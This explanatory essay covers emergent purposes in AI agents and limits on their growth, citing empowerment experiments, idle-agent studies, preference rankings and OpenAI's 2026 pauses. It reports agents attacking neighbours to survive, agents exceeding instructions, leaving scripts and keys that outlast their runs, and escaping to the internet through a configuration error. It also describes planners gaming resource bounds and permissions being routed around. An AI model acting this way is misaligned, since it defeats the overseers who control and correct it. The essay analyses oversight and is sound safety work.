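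When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can produce. If the office assistant can turn two settings on or off, it can produce four combinations, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. Permission to change two more settings raises this to sixteen combinations and 4 bits. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. Two actions that always have different results give 1 bit, but only about 0.53 bits if each has the other's result one time in ten. An agent gets no empowerment from watching random pictures that it cannot influence.

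An agent that is switched off can reach only one outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. This makes survival useful to any agent that tries to maximise its total empowerment over time. Suppose an agent has 2 bits of empowerment at every step and gives each step 95% of the weight of the one before. Its total is 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40 if it runs indefinitely, but only about 16 if it is switched off after ten steps.

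In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues tested whether this works in a complicated setting, Craftax-Classic. In this simplified Minecraft-style game, an agent collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and meets zombies and skeletons. The game itself gave the agent no reward; its only rewards came from the researchers' method for estimating and increasing empowerment.

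The method trains two policies together. One policy practises many different skills, and a separate program predicts from the results which skill the agent was using. If the program can tell many skills apart, the agent has a lot of control from its starting point. The other policy learns to reach starting points that give the agent this control. In each round of the game, this second policy acts for 100 steps, and then a skill takes over for up to 900.

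After a billion training steps, the agents reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements in a typical round, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that relied on intrinsic exploration and had the same amount of training. The first policy gathered wood and saplings and built a crafting table, and the skills then used these to make tools or place objects. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables as a sort of house when enemies came at night. Agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons.

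Survival was not directly rewarded. The researchers rewarded agents only for control over their inventory, the items they carry, because an agent rewarded for controlling its own health might learn skills for reducing it. But death ends all control over the inventory, so the reward still indirectly favoured survival. Ji and colleagues describe agents that received one point for every step they stayed alive, and these learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

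The evidence is better for gathering and crafting than for survival. Achievement counts come from five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds, whereas the examples of agents fending off enemies come from single runs. The counts are also an imperfect sign of empowerment. In one variation, the researchers changed the reward so that it encouraged more exploration but no longer validly estimated empowerment, and those agents reached more than nine achievements. Some of the behaviour may therefore come from exploration rather than a search for control.

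In these agents, gathering resources and staying alive are subgoals, and the reward for empowerment is the final goal. Researchers specified that reward but not the house or the fighting, so the experiment supports the prediction that new subgoals will appear but is little evidence about purposes that nobody assigned. It is also an important exception to LeCun's point about the coffee robot. A robot that seeks control has no task to finish, so its reason to stay on would last as long as an animal's reason to survive, even though the robot has no history of natural selection.

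The designers' choice of what to count still makes a great difference. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When Ji and colleagues counted control over all 42 measurements of the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When they counted only control over the ball's position, it walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. Similarly, an office assistant rewarded for control over its files would have a reason to seek spending authority only if money gave it more control over them.

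## What language-model agents do when given no task

While the office assistant is working on the accounts, nearly everything it does serves that task, so any purpose of its own would be hard to see. Several researchers have therefore given agents tools, memory and time but no task, told them to do what they liked, and recorded what they did. An activity that an agent keeps returning to may reflect a purpose that nobody assigned.

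### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents in a repeated cycle. In each cycle the agent reasoned, used its tools and ended with a private note to itself. The system then restarted it at once with that note and its earlier messages. The agent could also write, read, search and delete entries in a separate memory that lasted across cycles. It could message a human operator, who replied briefly but did not start conversations. The agent could not run code or act on the outside world.

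Szeider tested six models from 2025, running each three times for ten cycles. The 18 runs fell into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project and worked through it, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some wrote philosophy about what they were.

| Model | Runs with a project | Runs with experiments on itself | Runs with philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
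| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent began by reviewing what it knew about how ants find routes by following scent trails. By the fifth cycle it had invented a search method that used a second, repellent scent to mark bad routes. It then analysed the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes instead, and spent the final cycle explaining why the prediction had failed.

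Three of the six models each repeated a single pattern in all three runs. If each run's pattern had been random, with the overall frequencies in the table, that many models would have done so only about 3% of the time. Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their word choice, close to zero. This makes repetition more likely, although Grok 4 ran at exactly zero and still produced all three patterns. The evidence that the models differ is therefore fairly good, but three runs are too few to show that any one model always behaves the same way.

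No agent asked for more abilities, although they could have asked the operator. This counts against the idea that an idle agent will naturally seek wider permissions. No agent tried to continue after its session ended either, but this is weaker evidence because the system restarted every agent automatically.

The prompt supplied part of the purpose that the experiment was meant to leave open. In it, the designers told each agent that it had no external task, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator confirmed that it was to explore without guidance. An agent that chose to do nothing would have started another cycle. As with Voyager, the designers assigned exploration and left the agents to choose what to explore.

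The prompt's wording may also explain why agents focused on themselves in 11 of the 18 runs. The prompt described the agent's cycles, memory and notes to itself, and gave it almost nothing else to examine. But every model received the same prompt, so the wording cannot explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy.

Asking the agents would not settle what caused their behaviour. Szeider had each model continue the agents' recorded histories and rate, from 1 to 10, how much conscious experience the agents had. Ratings of some histories ranged from 1 to 9, depending on the model.

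### An agent that writes its own assignments

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) made choosing a task an explicit step. Their agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At the start of each run, it read any message from the user, consulted its long-term memory and wrote down a task. It then planned, ran code and looked at the results until it had finished. The system then cleared the record of the run, so the agent kept only the files it had made and what it had written in its memory file.

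In several runs without a task, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test whether a number is prime, perfect or square. It solved these problems well. Nachkov and colleagues point out that they are common exercises in the text that such models learn from.

The agent was much worse at choosing what to do next. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. It produced the most varied work when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for something more original, the next task improved, but the agent did not save the advice and soon lost it. It explored its own folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly.

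A missing note explains this agent's repeated work on square numbers better than a lasting interest in them does, though an observer who saw only the output might infer such an interest. Similarly, an unread bill could explain the office assistant's spending on backups. The study describes one small model qualitatively, so it does not measure how often any of this happens.

### Busy agents and idle ones

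Newer models do more when given no task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 20 sessions each of "free time" with a command line and web access. Each session lasted at most ten turns, and the agent could end it early. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used more tools and more turns, and covered more topics. The models' output was much more similar when they could only write. An automatic labeller classified 84% of their 400 essays as contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention.

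Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave an AI coding assistant a body on a virtual island for thirty hours, with a minimal instruction that mentioned no task or reward. Thirteen agents set up this way climbed hills, built towers, drew patterns and tested the island's physics. One discovered that throwing a rock produced blocks, and repeated the throw several times to check. The agents took up similar kinds of activity, but each agent's activities developed differently, and some techniques they learned let them do more afterwards. This is the clearest sign so far of new activities building on one another without an assigned task.

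Other agents did very little. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave ten models records to read in public-service settings but no set task, and 80.3% of runs were idle. Agents looked at the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something or chose a task in only 18.7%. They often reread the same files. With an explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents that ran for long periods and at one stage received an income of $15 a day. Their outputs became more distinct from one another over time, but they mostly reacted to messages and started little activity themselves until the researchers changed the system.

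The setting accounts for some of the contrast. In *Read and Ignore*, agents said they needed an instruction in 32.4% of the public-service runs, but in only 1.2% of runs in an empty test environment. Agents probably take a workplace's records and procedures as a sign that somebody is in charge, and "free time" as an invitation to pursue a hobby. An office assistant without work in August is closer to the public-service case. Small models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, asked for instructions most often, so a stronger assistant might do more. Still, most of these agents did nothing with their freedom, whereas the agents of July 2026, which had impossible tasks, built an organisation within days.

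In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, described conversations between pairs of copies that had been given no subject. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence, and many moved on to mutual thanks, spiritual language or silence. Each copy replies to text that the other has just written, so a slight leaning towards a subject can grow with every turn. To find out whether the copies were pursuing that ending, someone would have to change the subject and see whether they steered the conversation back.

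### Preferences on paper and in practice

Free time shows what a model does first, but not how it would rank the alternatives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured rankings by asking 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the formula

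P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less favourable to future changes in their own values, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that present models resist such changes. Larger models also ranked gaining power by force lower than smaller models did.

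One criticism is that these numbers depend on the task the model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size could turn a rate of four lives for one into about ten for one when the model writes for a different audience.

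Forced choices can also create a preference where there is little or none. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models give neutral answers in concrete situations, many consistently answered that it depended or that the options were equal. Agreement between their abstract values and their choices then fell to about zero or below.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating these rankings as purposes, because models did not produce better work for outcomes they ranked higher. The paper replicated the coherent rankings in seven models, then set writing tasks and told the models that the best entry would win funding for an outcome they had ranked high or low. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models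 were capable of better work, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to some consequences, as their work got worse when success would fund something harmful.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this gap between words and actions by making models do the tasks they chose. When tedious and creative tasks were equally long, models more often chose a shorter version of the tedious ones, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of the creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, and nearly always preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of essay they wrote when free to choose.

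Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. But a language model wrote all the questions of the kind the models preferred, while people wrote the rest, so the models may have been responding to something in the wording. Some models also had a strong bias towards the first or second option, which the researchers had to remove statistically. A preference can also be stable without mattering much. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found strong, reproducible preferences for features as slight as a word's length or sound.

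### A world where agents can starve

Staying alive would be a more serious purpose than avoiding dull work. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested whether agents would try to survive in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures gathering food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1. A food source supplied 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

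In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt also said that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct, but the drop is at least as good evidence that the prompt's wording affects behaviour. Judging by the percentages, there were probably six trials per condition, and with so few, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

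Another test told agents to fetch treasure. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, four models complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial. Like the coffee robot, the four that often refused may have protected themselves only because dying would stop them delivering the treasure. A better test would use a poison that kills only after the agent has delivered it.

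The prompt also hinted at survival as a goal, although it didn't instruct the agents to survive. It used the word "die", and each agent's status report listed its descendants and the number of steps it had survived. Most of the available actions involved food, fighting or reproduction. Other researchers have reported that some models interfere with attempts to switch them off, but critics attribute much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

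### Text, prompt or model

These results have three possible explanations. The agents may be imitating what people write about free time, danger and AI. They may be responding to cues in the prompt. Or each model may have its own disposition, a tendency that shows up whatever the prompt says.

Imitation is the best explanation for what the agents have in common. It accounts for the beginners' programming exercises, and probably for much of the fear of starving. Masumori and Ikegami favour it as the explanation for survival behaviour, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text makes the rankings of large models converge. Even the dislike of tedious work could come from imitating human complaints about it. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so imitation alone does not explain why they behave so differently under the same prompt.

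The prompt's wording strongly affects how much agents do and how they see their situation. One sentence may have stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks, and how often agents asked for instructions depended on the setting. The models' dispositions best explain the differences that remain when the prompt is held constant, such as o3's projects and Opus 4.1's philosophy. These explanations can all be true, since a disposition may come from human text and appear only with certain prompts.

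Separating them would require varying the model and the prompt independently. Researchers could take an open model released as both a base version, trained only to predict text, and a finished assistant, then train a second assistant from the same base in a different way. All three would get the same tools, a way to stop, and several prompts, including an invitation to explore, an offer of free time, a bare list of tools and a description of a quiet office. The base version does not reliably follow instructions, so it would need the opening of an agent's log to continue.

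| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The base version already tends towards the same activities as both assistants |
| Wording of the prompt | Activities change with the setting, and both assistants change in the same way |
| Disposition of the model | Each assistant returns to its own activities in every setting, although both share a base |

Even the last result could come from a habit rather than a purpose. To tell which, the researchers would have to obstruct the assistant's project. Suppose an assistant keeps designing search methods based on ants. They could make its memory reject any entry about ants, leave another kind of storage open, and tell it plainly that nobody needs the work. If it then turns to prime numbers, it had a habit of starting projects. If it keeps moving the ant project to whatever storage is still open, it is pursuing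 a purpose that nobody assigned.

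## What limits the growth of subprocesses and purposes

The office supplies the storage, computing time and permissions that an assistant needs, even for a project of its own. The office can therefore limit how much the assistant does, but this may have little effect on what the assistant is trying to achieve. The limits below differ in whether they restrain the assistant's activity or its goals.

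### Budget

Every subprocess uses computing time that somebody has to pay for. It can keep running only if it brings in more than it costs to run or if someone keeps paying for it anyway. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing what one more agent adds with what it costs, including maintenance.

A budget works best against fast growth. Suppose a faulty program doubles its number of copies every hour, and each copy costs 0.01 an hour. A budget of 100 stops it in the 14th hour, and a budget ten times larger stops it in the 17th. But an hourly backup at 0.01 a run costs only 7.20 a month, so the smaller budget would last more than a year and the larger one more than eleven years. A budget also limits only the total spent, so the assistant can still decide what to spend it on.

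A resource limit also restricts only the resources it covers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources that researchers should track when comparing agent systems: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time taken, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. The list doesn't include the staff's attention. If the office limits the tokens each agent may use, the planner can get round the limit by starting more agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by having all the agents in a system share one allowance, which also covers hidden reasoning and messages between agents. The run may end when the allowance is used up.

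Budgets also fail to limit growth when the payer does not know what the money is being used for. OpenAI unintentionally paid for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents used computing time that it had allocated to security exercises. The agents did not need to earn money to fund the attack.

### Coordination

Subprocesses that work together also use resources to stay in step. Suppose each process adds 10 to the value of the work, and each pair of processes costs 0.5 to coordinate. With n processes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the net value is

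V(n) = 10n − 0.5 × n(n − 1)/2.

The value of the work grows in proportion to n, but the loss from links between processes grows roughly with n². If each process instead links only to one coordinator, and each link also subtracts 0.5, the net value is 9.5n.

| Processes | Net value if every pair coordinates | Net value with one coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.5 | 95 |
| 20 | 105 | 190 |
| 21 | 105 | 199.5 |
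| 30 | 82.5 | 285 |
| 41 | 0 | 389.5 |

When every pair of processes coordinates, the net value peaks at 105 with 20 or 21 processes and falls to zero at 41. With a coordinator, the cost grows linearly and the net value has no peak.

A planner maximising total net value would stop at 20 processes, but the group grows larger if each process decides for itself whether to join. Suppose each process gains the 10 that it adds and loses half of what each of its pairs subtracts from the total. A newcomer to a group of n then loses 0.25n, so processes gain by joining until the group has 40 members, when total net value has fallen to 10. The agents on OpenAI's message board also joined one at a time, and none of them was responsible for deciding the group's size.

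The coordinator has a limit too, because it has to read what the other agents send. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts the tokens in each message twice, since one agent writes them and another reads them. It also treats the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as a limit on how many agents can report to a coordinator. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each report has 4,000, the coordinator can read 50 reports. Reports of 1,000 tokens would raise this to 200 but leave out more of the detail the coordinator needs.

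### What happens when researchers add agents

In real systems, the gain per process is not a constant 10. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much agents gain from working in groups, using 260 combinations of model, task and group structure on six benchmarks. Some groups had a coordinator, some had members that debated one another, some had both, and in others the members worked separately and a program joined their answers.

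Averaged over all tasks and structures, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely. On a financial analysis benchmark, a group with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, a group whose members worked separately lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%.

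The records of individual runs suggest why. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another read news about regulation. In one planning task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The group with a coordinator assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

Groups took far more turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 on average, a group with a coordinator 27.7 and a debating group 26.1. At first sight this contradicts the worked example, where a coordinator saves so much. But the groups were small, and with three agents there are three pairs to coordinate or three links to a coordinator, so the two structures should cost about the same. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns to the formula

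T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The exponent lies between 1, which would mean that the number of turns grows linearly with the number of agents, and 2, which would mean that it grows with the number of pairs of agents. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but this is an extrapolation. In a separate test with up to nine agents, groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's cases. If so, groups of agents will help on fewer of today's tasks as models improve. The threshold comes from a regression term that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many terms at once, but it correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on two benchmarks.

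A group of agents usually makes more calls to the model than a single agent does, so when the group does better, the extra computation may be the reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies with this in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single run answered 67.0% of questions correctly, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, 74.7%. The debate's gain over a single run therefore need not have come from debating. Across the nine studies, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that could make several attempts or had a matched budget.

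Debate is expensive because each agent reads what the others wrote. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With r at one half, two rounds among five agents use as much as 20 attempts, and two rounds among ten agents use as much as 65. The K(K − 1) in the formula is twice the number of pairs.

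Other studies also found that adding agents or coordinating them does not always improve results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same number of thinking tokens. Anthropic's comparison of coordinated and independent searches for security flaws found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose with the number of agents and then fell, and on logical reasoning one model was less accurate with eight agents than with one.

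Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents building web applications from 1 to 32. In most tasks, tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but total tokens kept rising. Tokens measure resource use, so this does not mean that eight agents produced the best software.

A coordinator removes the peak only if each extra process still adds something new. Agents that run on the same model often make the same mistakes, so *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a small trial to estimate how many agents in a group contribute independent evidence. By a standard statistical formula, 20 agents whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 provide as much evidence as about 4.2 independent agents, and adding more agents never raises this to five.

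Better design can still raise the limit. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, gave agents a searchable store of shared messages. Each search returned only a few messages, so agents did not have to read more per search as the group grew. With a small model, going from one agent to sixteen raised the score on a web research benchmark from 38.1% to 65.3%. With a stronger model and about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight agents with the store scored 79.8%, compared with 72.0% for four independent agents. On a software benchmark the gains stopped at eight agents, but Qi and colleagues report that groups can keep improving up to 128 agents.

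Coordination therefore limits how many subprocesses are worth having for a given task and design, but a system can still start more than that. Poor returns restrain growth only if the planner or the staff measure them and respond. An office that never compares five searchers with one may keep running five.

### Permissions

A missing permission can rule out a kind of subprocess altogether, however valuable it would be. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program should have only the permissions its job requires. In the office, the searcher could read the web but not the client files, and the coder could write only to a working folder.

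Least privilege is hard to apply because people often don't know what a permission makes possible. OpenAI's agents needed access to a shared service to install software, and they used it as a message board. Least privilege also doesn't restrict what a system can achieve with the actions it is permitted. A scheduler allowed to start backup jobs can start one or a thousand unless something else limits the number.

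People also widen permissions because a missing one stops the work and somebody complains the same day. An unneeded permission causes no visible problem, and removing it might break a job that nobody remembers. A general assistant makes this worse because the office can't list its tasks in advance. If the office grants two permissions a month and never removes any, the assistant has 24 extra permissions after a year. If each one expires after three months, it has only six extra.

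Permissions also accumulate when one part can ask another to act for it. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case involving a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and users could tell it where to save its debugging output. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file in that folder, gave that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

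In the office, a searcher with no permission to write files could overwrite the accounts in the same way, by submitting a job to a scheduler that can write to every folder. One remedy is to run each delegated job with only the permissions shared by the part that submits it and the part that runs it. The searcher's job could then write nothing. In a long chain, however, each further part can only reduce the permissions, so useful jobs start to fail. The simplest fix is then to give every part every permission.

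Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July incident, OpenAI reduced "standing privileges", which are permissions that a program keeps even when no task needs them. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The wider security changes took substantial engineering work and delayed research, which helps explain why companies don't make such changes sooner.

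A missing permission blocks one route to an outcome. If the assistant only had a habit of using that route, the behaviour stops. If its purpose is to reach the outcome, it may look for another route or ask for the permission, because the block limits its actions without removing the purpose.

### Objectives

A developer can also limit a system through the goal they give it. Drexler argued in 2019 that optimising a system more strongly for a bounded task makes it less likely to take over resources, as long as the developer penalises the use of resources. Activity beyond what the task requires uses time and computing power without earning any reward, so strong optimisation removes it.

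Suppose a developer trains two planners on 1,000 bookkeeping jobs. Both get every job right, but one starts a single searcher per job and the other starts three. If each correct job scores 1 point, both planners score 1,000, and training doesn't favour either. If 0.01 points are also deducted for each searcher, they score 990 and 970, and training favours the planner with less surplus activity. Longer and harder training is likely to leave less of the surplus.

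This argument is strong for activity that occurs during training and is counted as resource use. It is weaker for purposes, since an unwanted purpose may cause no surplus activity until circumstances change. The agent that learned to run to the end of the level in CoinRun did nothing wasteful in training, because the coin was always there. A penalty for each step would not have distinguished it from an agent that had learned to seek the coin. Penalising resource use can also remove useful precautions. If no disk ever fails in training, backups use resources without any benefit, and the planner learns not to make them.

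A time limit on a goal weakens the case for gathering resources, since a purchase that takes three tasks to pay for itself is not worth making when only two remain. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) describes intelligence as acquiring and adapting knowledge to serve time-bounded goals with limited resources. In its design, deadlines set by the user steer the system's exploration towards the task, and the system recalculates its plans whenever its goals or knowledge change. For example, a factory machine might be ordered to stop assembling one product immediately and start another.

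A system that worked this way would pass the instruction test, because it would drop a subgoal as soon as the goal behind it changed. Steunebrink and colleagues outline a design but don't report how well it does this in practice. The system would also need to keep track of every subprocess. A planner that recalculates its whole plan on 31 March will still leave the hourly backups running if it no longer has a record of them.

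A goal can also set a level at which the result is good enough. If the office accepted any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing correct accounts, it would avoid the endless checking that a goal of maximum certainty allows. It would also have no reason to prefer a plan with fifty backups to a plan with one if both reached 95%, but the rule would still allow the larger plan.

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter version in *Quantilizers* (2016). The system starts from the plans that an ordinary, trusted assistant might propose, ranks them, and picks at random from the best fraction q. If a share h of the ordinary plans would be harmful, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most h/q. When one plan in 10,000 is harmful and the system picks from the best tenth, the chance is at most one in 1,000. Lowering q gives better plans but weakens the guarantee. Repetition also weakens it, since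 1,000 independent choices, each with a one in 1,000 risk, would include at least one harmful plan about 63% of the time.

The main objection to all such bounds is that an optimiser will exploit a badly specified one. Suppose the office tells the planner to use no more than ten subprocesses. The planner could write one large program that does the work of fifty. If the limit is 200 a month on the company card, the planner could run jobs on the staff's laptops, using electricity that someone else pays for. In both cases the planner obeys the bound as written but defeats its purpose, which is reward hacking applied to a bound instead of a reward.

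The pressure that Drexler relied on to remove surplus activity can instead shift it to resources that the developer doesn't measure. The outcome depends on how completely the developer measures resource use. Drexler's argument is therefore most convincing for tasks such as translation, where the system takes in text, returns text and can do little else. It is least convincing for an assistant with a command line and a bank login, which can use many resources that its designers never thought to measure.

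### Pruning

Whatever the goal, somebody can still remove parts that no longer serve it. The simplest method is an expiry date. If the February backup job had been set to end on 31 March unless someone renewed it, it would have stopped without the planner having to keep track of it. Whoever renews a job should have to name the goal it now serves. Expiry dates fail if the planner can renew its own jobs automatically, or if staff receive so many requests that they approve them all without reading them.

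Idleness is a poor sign that a process is useless. A rule that deletes anything idle for 90 days would delete a script that prepares the annual accounts and does nothing for the other eleven months, but keep an unwanted backup that runs every hour. If processes also vary and copy themselves, the rule favours those that run often enough to avoid deletion, whether or not they are useful. In the earlier calculation, removing about 9% of a variant's copies each round stopped its spread, but this rule would not remove the copies of a variant that runs that often.

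The shared store that Qi and colleagues designed uses a milder form of pruning. A message ranks higher in searches when later messages refer to it, and loses that advantage over time if the references stop. The store never deletes anything, so an agent can still find an old message by searching for its subject. The ranking reduces clutter, but it wouldn't reliably get rid of an old instruction.

A system can also test a new part before keeping it. ELITE, the coding agent that improved itself without scores, got worse when the researchers removed its automatic checks. An older method, which Ren and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s, continues the test after the part is in use. His "success-story algorithm" undoes a system's changes to itself unless they have helped it earn reward faster over the long term.

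Suppose the assistant has earned 100 points in 100 days, an average of 1 a day. It added a tool on day 60 and has since earned 48 points in 40 days, or 1.2 a day. It added another on day 80 and has since earned 22 points in 20 days, or 1.1 a day. The algorithm removes the newer tool because 1.1 is lower than 1.2, and keeps the older one because 1.2 is higher than 1. The method doesn't require information about what a tool is for, but it can't tell whether a rate fell because the tool was bad or because the work was harder that month. It also depends on the reward, so it will keep a tool that raises the score in a way the office would dislike.

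Pruning stored notes and jobs can restrain the purposes that depend on them. For example, deleting the note that client files must always have a copy off site removes the instruction that would lead the planner to open a new account in May. But pruning does not change a tendency in the model itself, which can lead it to write the same note again.

### Withdrawal from outside

A developer can also stop the whole system, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, Help Net Security reports, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It had also halted work in its research clusters where models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI took these steps because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber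 risk in its safety framework. It restarted the large run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

The September pause covered training and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. News reports differ on the cause. The Norwegian Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* connects it with agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The dates fit the second account better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start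 of the pause on 20 September, the day of the incident.

Both pauses have therefore ended. Training resumed without internet access, so OpenAI returned the computing time but not all the permissions. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, OpenAI expects to need further pauses as the technology develops.

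OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a research task. Each task now needs permission from a central service before its model can answer, and a decision to stop the task takes effect within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the service fails, every request stops until the service recovers. In effect, each task's permission expires after a few seconds. But refusing permission would not stop an ordinary script that an agent has left on another machine, because the script does not need answers from the model. In July, agents left behind scripts, tools and access keys that could outlast their runs.

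On 30 November 2026, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build its successors, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Smaller-scale research continues during the postponement, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

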